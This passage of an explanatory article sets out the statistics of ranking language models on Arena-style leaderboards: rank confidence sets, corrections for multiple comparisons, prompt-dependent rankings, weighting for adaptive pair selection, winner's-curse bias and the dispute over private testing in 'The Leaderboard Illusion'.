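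#### Why analysts should not bootstrap the ranks directly

Mogstad and colleagues prove that a seemingly simpler method, ranking the models in each bootstrap sample and reporting the middle 95% of each model's ranks, can fail when there are more than two models and some are tied or nearly tied. If all the models have equal ability, they all rank first by the definition above. But a model that happened to score near the middle would almost never come first in a bootstrap sample, so its range would miss the true rank. With ties, the coverage approaches zero as the number of models grows. The ranges in the CoArena design have the same weakness because they also come from repeatedly ranking randomly drawn abilities.

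### What Arena's rank spread guarantees

Arena publishes two kinds of rank for each model. The raw rank is the position of the model's score. The rank spread runs from the best rank the model could hold to the worst:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lower limits are above this model's upper limit.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limits are above this model's lower limit.

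Arena uses the same calculation as Klein and colleagues but without the wider intervals, since it left its intervals unchanged when it introduced the spread. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, each calculated for one model alone, the rule keeps the chance of a false claim to at most 5% only for a pair of models chosen in advance.

The rule doesn't guarantee that a model's rank spread contains its true rank 95% of the time. In the example of 70 equal models with independent errors, a given model has a 16% chance of being falsely separated from at least one other model, and there is a 92% chance that the chart contains at least one false separation. Adding up the intervals' 5% error rates doesn't give a useful upper limit on the chance of an error, because the total reaches 100% with 20 models.

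Widening the intervals would solve the problem. *Ranking with Confidence* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same best-and-worst rule to rank candidates from voters' ballots, but gives each interval a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/N for N candidates. For 70 models, this means 99.93% intervals, which are about 1.7 times as long as 95% intervals. Simultaneous intervals for differences would give narrower spreads with the same guarantee, if Arena accounted for the correlations between its scores.

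Arena also calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when its interval rule places one above the other. Suppose X's interval lies entirely above Y's, and a third model, Z, has a wide interval that overlaps both. X could be first or second and Y could be second or third, so Arena would call them tied.

The spreads are often very wide even without the correction. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, looked at Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026. The highest-ranked model could have held any rank from 1 to 29, and the top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

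### Rankings that depend on the prompt

A model may be first for one kind of prompt and last for another. Avelar Menendez and colleagues let each model's Bradley-Terry ability depend on features x of the prompt:

$$\theta_i(x)=\beta_{0i}+x^{\top}\beta_i$$

Here β<sub>i</sub> describes how model i's ability changes with each feature. For any chosen feature values x, they calculate intervals for the differences in ability between models, using the maximum over pairs, and turn these intervals into rank sets.

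They applied this to ten models in a dataset of about 140,000 Arena votes, leaving out ties. Ten tags, such as "Code" and "Creativity", described the prompts. The table shows estimated ranks with 95% rank sets in brackets.

| Prompt | Grok-4 | Qwen-Max | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 5 [3–8] | 1 [1–4] | 2 [1–4] |
| Creativity only | 1 [1–2] | 4 [2–9] | 3 [2–7] |
| Specificity only | 1 [1] | 10 [6–10] | 3 [2–9] |
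| Problem solving only | 9 [6–10] | 2 [1–8] | 3 [1–8] |

Grok-4 ranked last on prompts that combined several tags typical of complex coding, and its rank set contained only rank 10. It ranked first on prompts with a combination of creative tags, where its rank set contained only rank 1. Differences this large are good evidence that a single ranking hides real strengths and weaknesses.

Each of these sets has 95% coverage for one model and one kind of prompt. The results for single tags include 100 such sets, so about five could miss the true rank, and the 95% guarantee does not apply to a result chosen because it is the most striking. The formula also assumes that the effects of the tags are additive. The results for single-tag prompts partly depend on this assumption because many real prompts have several tags.

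A second analysis ranked five older models at different prompt lengths, using confidence sets that cover all five ranks at once. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens, the sets placed GPT-4-1106 first, GPT-4-0613 second and Vicuna-7b last. Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model could have held any rank. The effects of length were too uncertain there to support a ranking, so this result does not show that the models are equally good at long prompts. The 95% confidence level applies to all five ranks at any one length, but not to the entire curve of ranks against length.

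Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models*, had earlier allowed abilities to vary with the prompt without assuming that the relationship is linear. They test a more demanding claim, that one model is better than another on every prompt in a domain, such as a branch of medicine. Their diagram has an arrow for each certified difference, so readers don't have to guess from overlapping ranges of ranks which pairs are certified. With 95% confidence, the true order is one of those that agree with all the arrows. For models A, B and C, if the only arrows are from A to B and from A to C, the order of B and C is undecided.

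### When the platform chooses the pairs

Arenas often use earlier votes to decide which models to show next, for example by pairing models with similar scores. If the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fit the votes exactly, the ranking can depend on which pairs were shown. Two platforms with identical users could then publish different rankings because they chose pairs differently, no matter how many votes they collected.

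Sargent and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by 1/π, where π is the probability with which the platform chose that pair. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance of appearing counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance. To recover some of the precision lost to unequal weights, their method, PP-Rank, also uses a language model's predictions of how people would vote on many prompts that nobody has rated. It corrects the predictions with the human votes and relies on them less when they are poor. The method produces simultaneous intervals and rank sets for all the models.

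They tested it with real prompts and answers from ten models, but used a reward model to simulate the human votes. The platform usually chose pairs from the current top five. Each trial had 10,000 votes. The table shows the lowest coverage of the nominal 90% intervals for the 45 pairwise differences between models.

| Method | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|
| Votes only, unweighted | 40% |
| Votes only, weighted | 88% |
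| Language-model judge only | 0% |
| PP-Rank | 88% |

PP-Rank's rank sets were 10% narrower than those from weighted votes alone. In another experiment, where the platform concentrated on pairs that could settle which model was best, PP-Rank correctly certified the best model in 74% of trials, compared with 52% for weighted votes alone. The gain depends on how well the language-model judge predicts the votes, and real people may be harder to predict than the reward model. The coverage results are more general, because the weighting works even when the judge is poor.

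### Is the top model the best?

To show that a model is the best, an analyst must show that it is better than every other model, which requires less correction for multiple comparisons than testing every pair. If two equally good models compete, an ordinary 5% test of the leader against the runner-up wrongly declares a winner 5% of the time. With ten equally good models and equal, independent errors, it does so only about 0.1% of the time, because the leader usually has a close rival. A false claim is most likely when only two models are in contention, so the test needs no correction when the errors are equal and independent. If the standard errors differ, the analyst should test the leader against every other model, because a model with few votes may be better than the leader even if it ranks far below it.

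The top model usually ranks first partly because of luck, so its estimated ability tends to be too high. If the models are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest estimate is on average 1.5 standard errors too high among 10 models and 2.2 among 50. Among 70 such models, the leader's 95% interval would lie entirely above its true ability 83% of the time. Rank sets do not correct this bias, because they describe a model's position, not its ability. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again with new questions or votes and report only the new result.

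#### Private testing and the Leaderboard Illusion

A developer can create the same bias before a model reaches the leaderboard by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena allowed this. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard.

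*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a simulation to estimate the benefit of testing several versions, but its results are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

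Part of any gain is luck and part is real improvement. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of v and their estimates have a standard error of s, the expected gain from publishing the best of N is

$$c_N\sqrt{v^2+s^2}$$

where c<sub>N</sub> is the average maximum of N standard normal values, about 2.0 for 27 versions. Luck accounts for a fraction s²/(v² + s²) of the gain. With 2,000 votes against well-measured opponents of similar ability, s is about 8 Elo points. If the 27 versions were identical, the best score would be about 16 points too high. If v were 20 points, the gain would be about 43 points, but only 6 of them would be luck.

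This supports LMArena's argument that a large gain must come mostly from a better model. But "better" means better liked by Arena's voters, and a developer who can try 27 versions on those voters has an advantage over one who submits a single model. LMArena replies that every developer may test as many versions as the system can handle, that this policy has been public since March 2024, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and believe that only some developers knew they could test models privately.

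They also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena points out that the confidence intervals overlap, and a direct test gives a z of about 1.1, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. But that also makes publishing the higher score misleading, since a developer could gain 17 points without changing the model. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap has a z of about 2.2, so it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

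The dispute also concerns access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the platform's data. In their experiment, training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with human voters.

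Singh and colleagues want the platform to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena instead promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after its release. New votes do reduce the bias, as LMArena argues, but they do not remove it while the old votes still count. In the example of 27 identical versions, 2,000 new votes would reduce the error from 16 points to about 8. Calculating the published score from the new votes alone would remove the bias.
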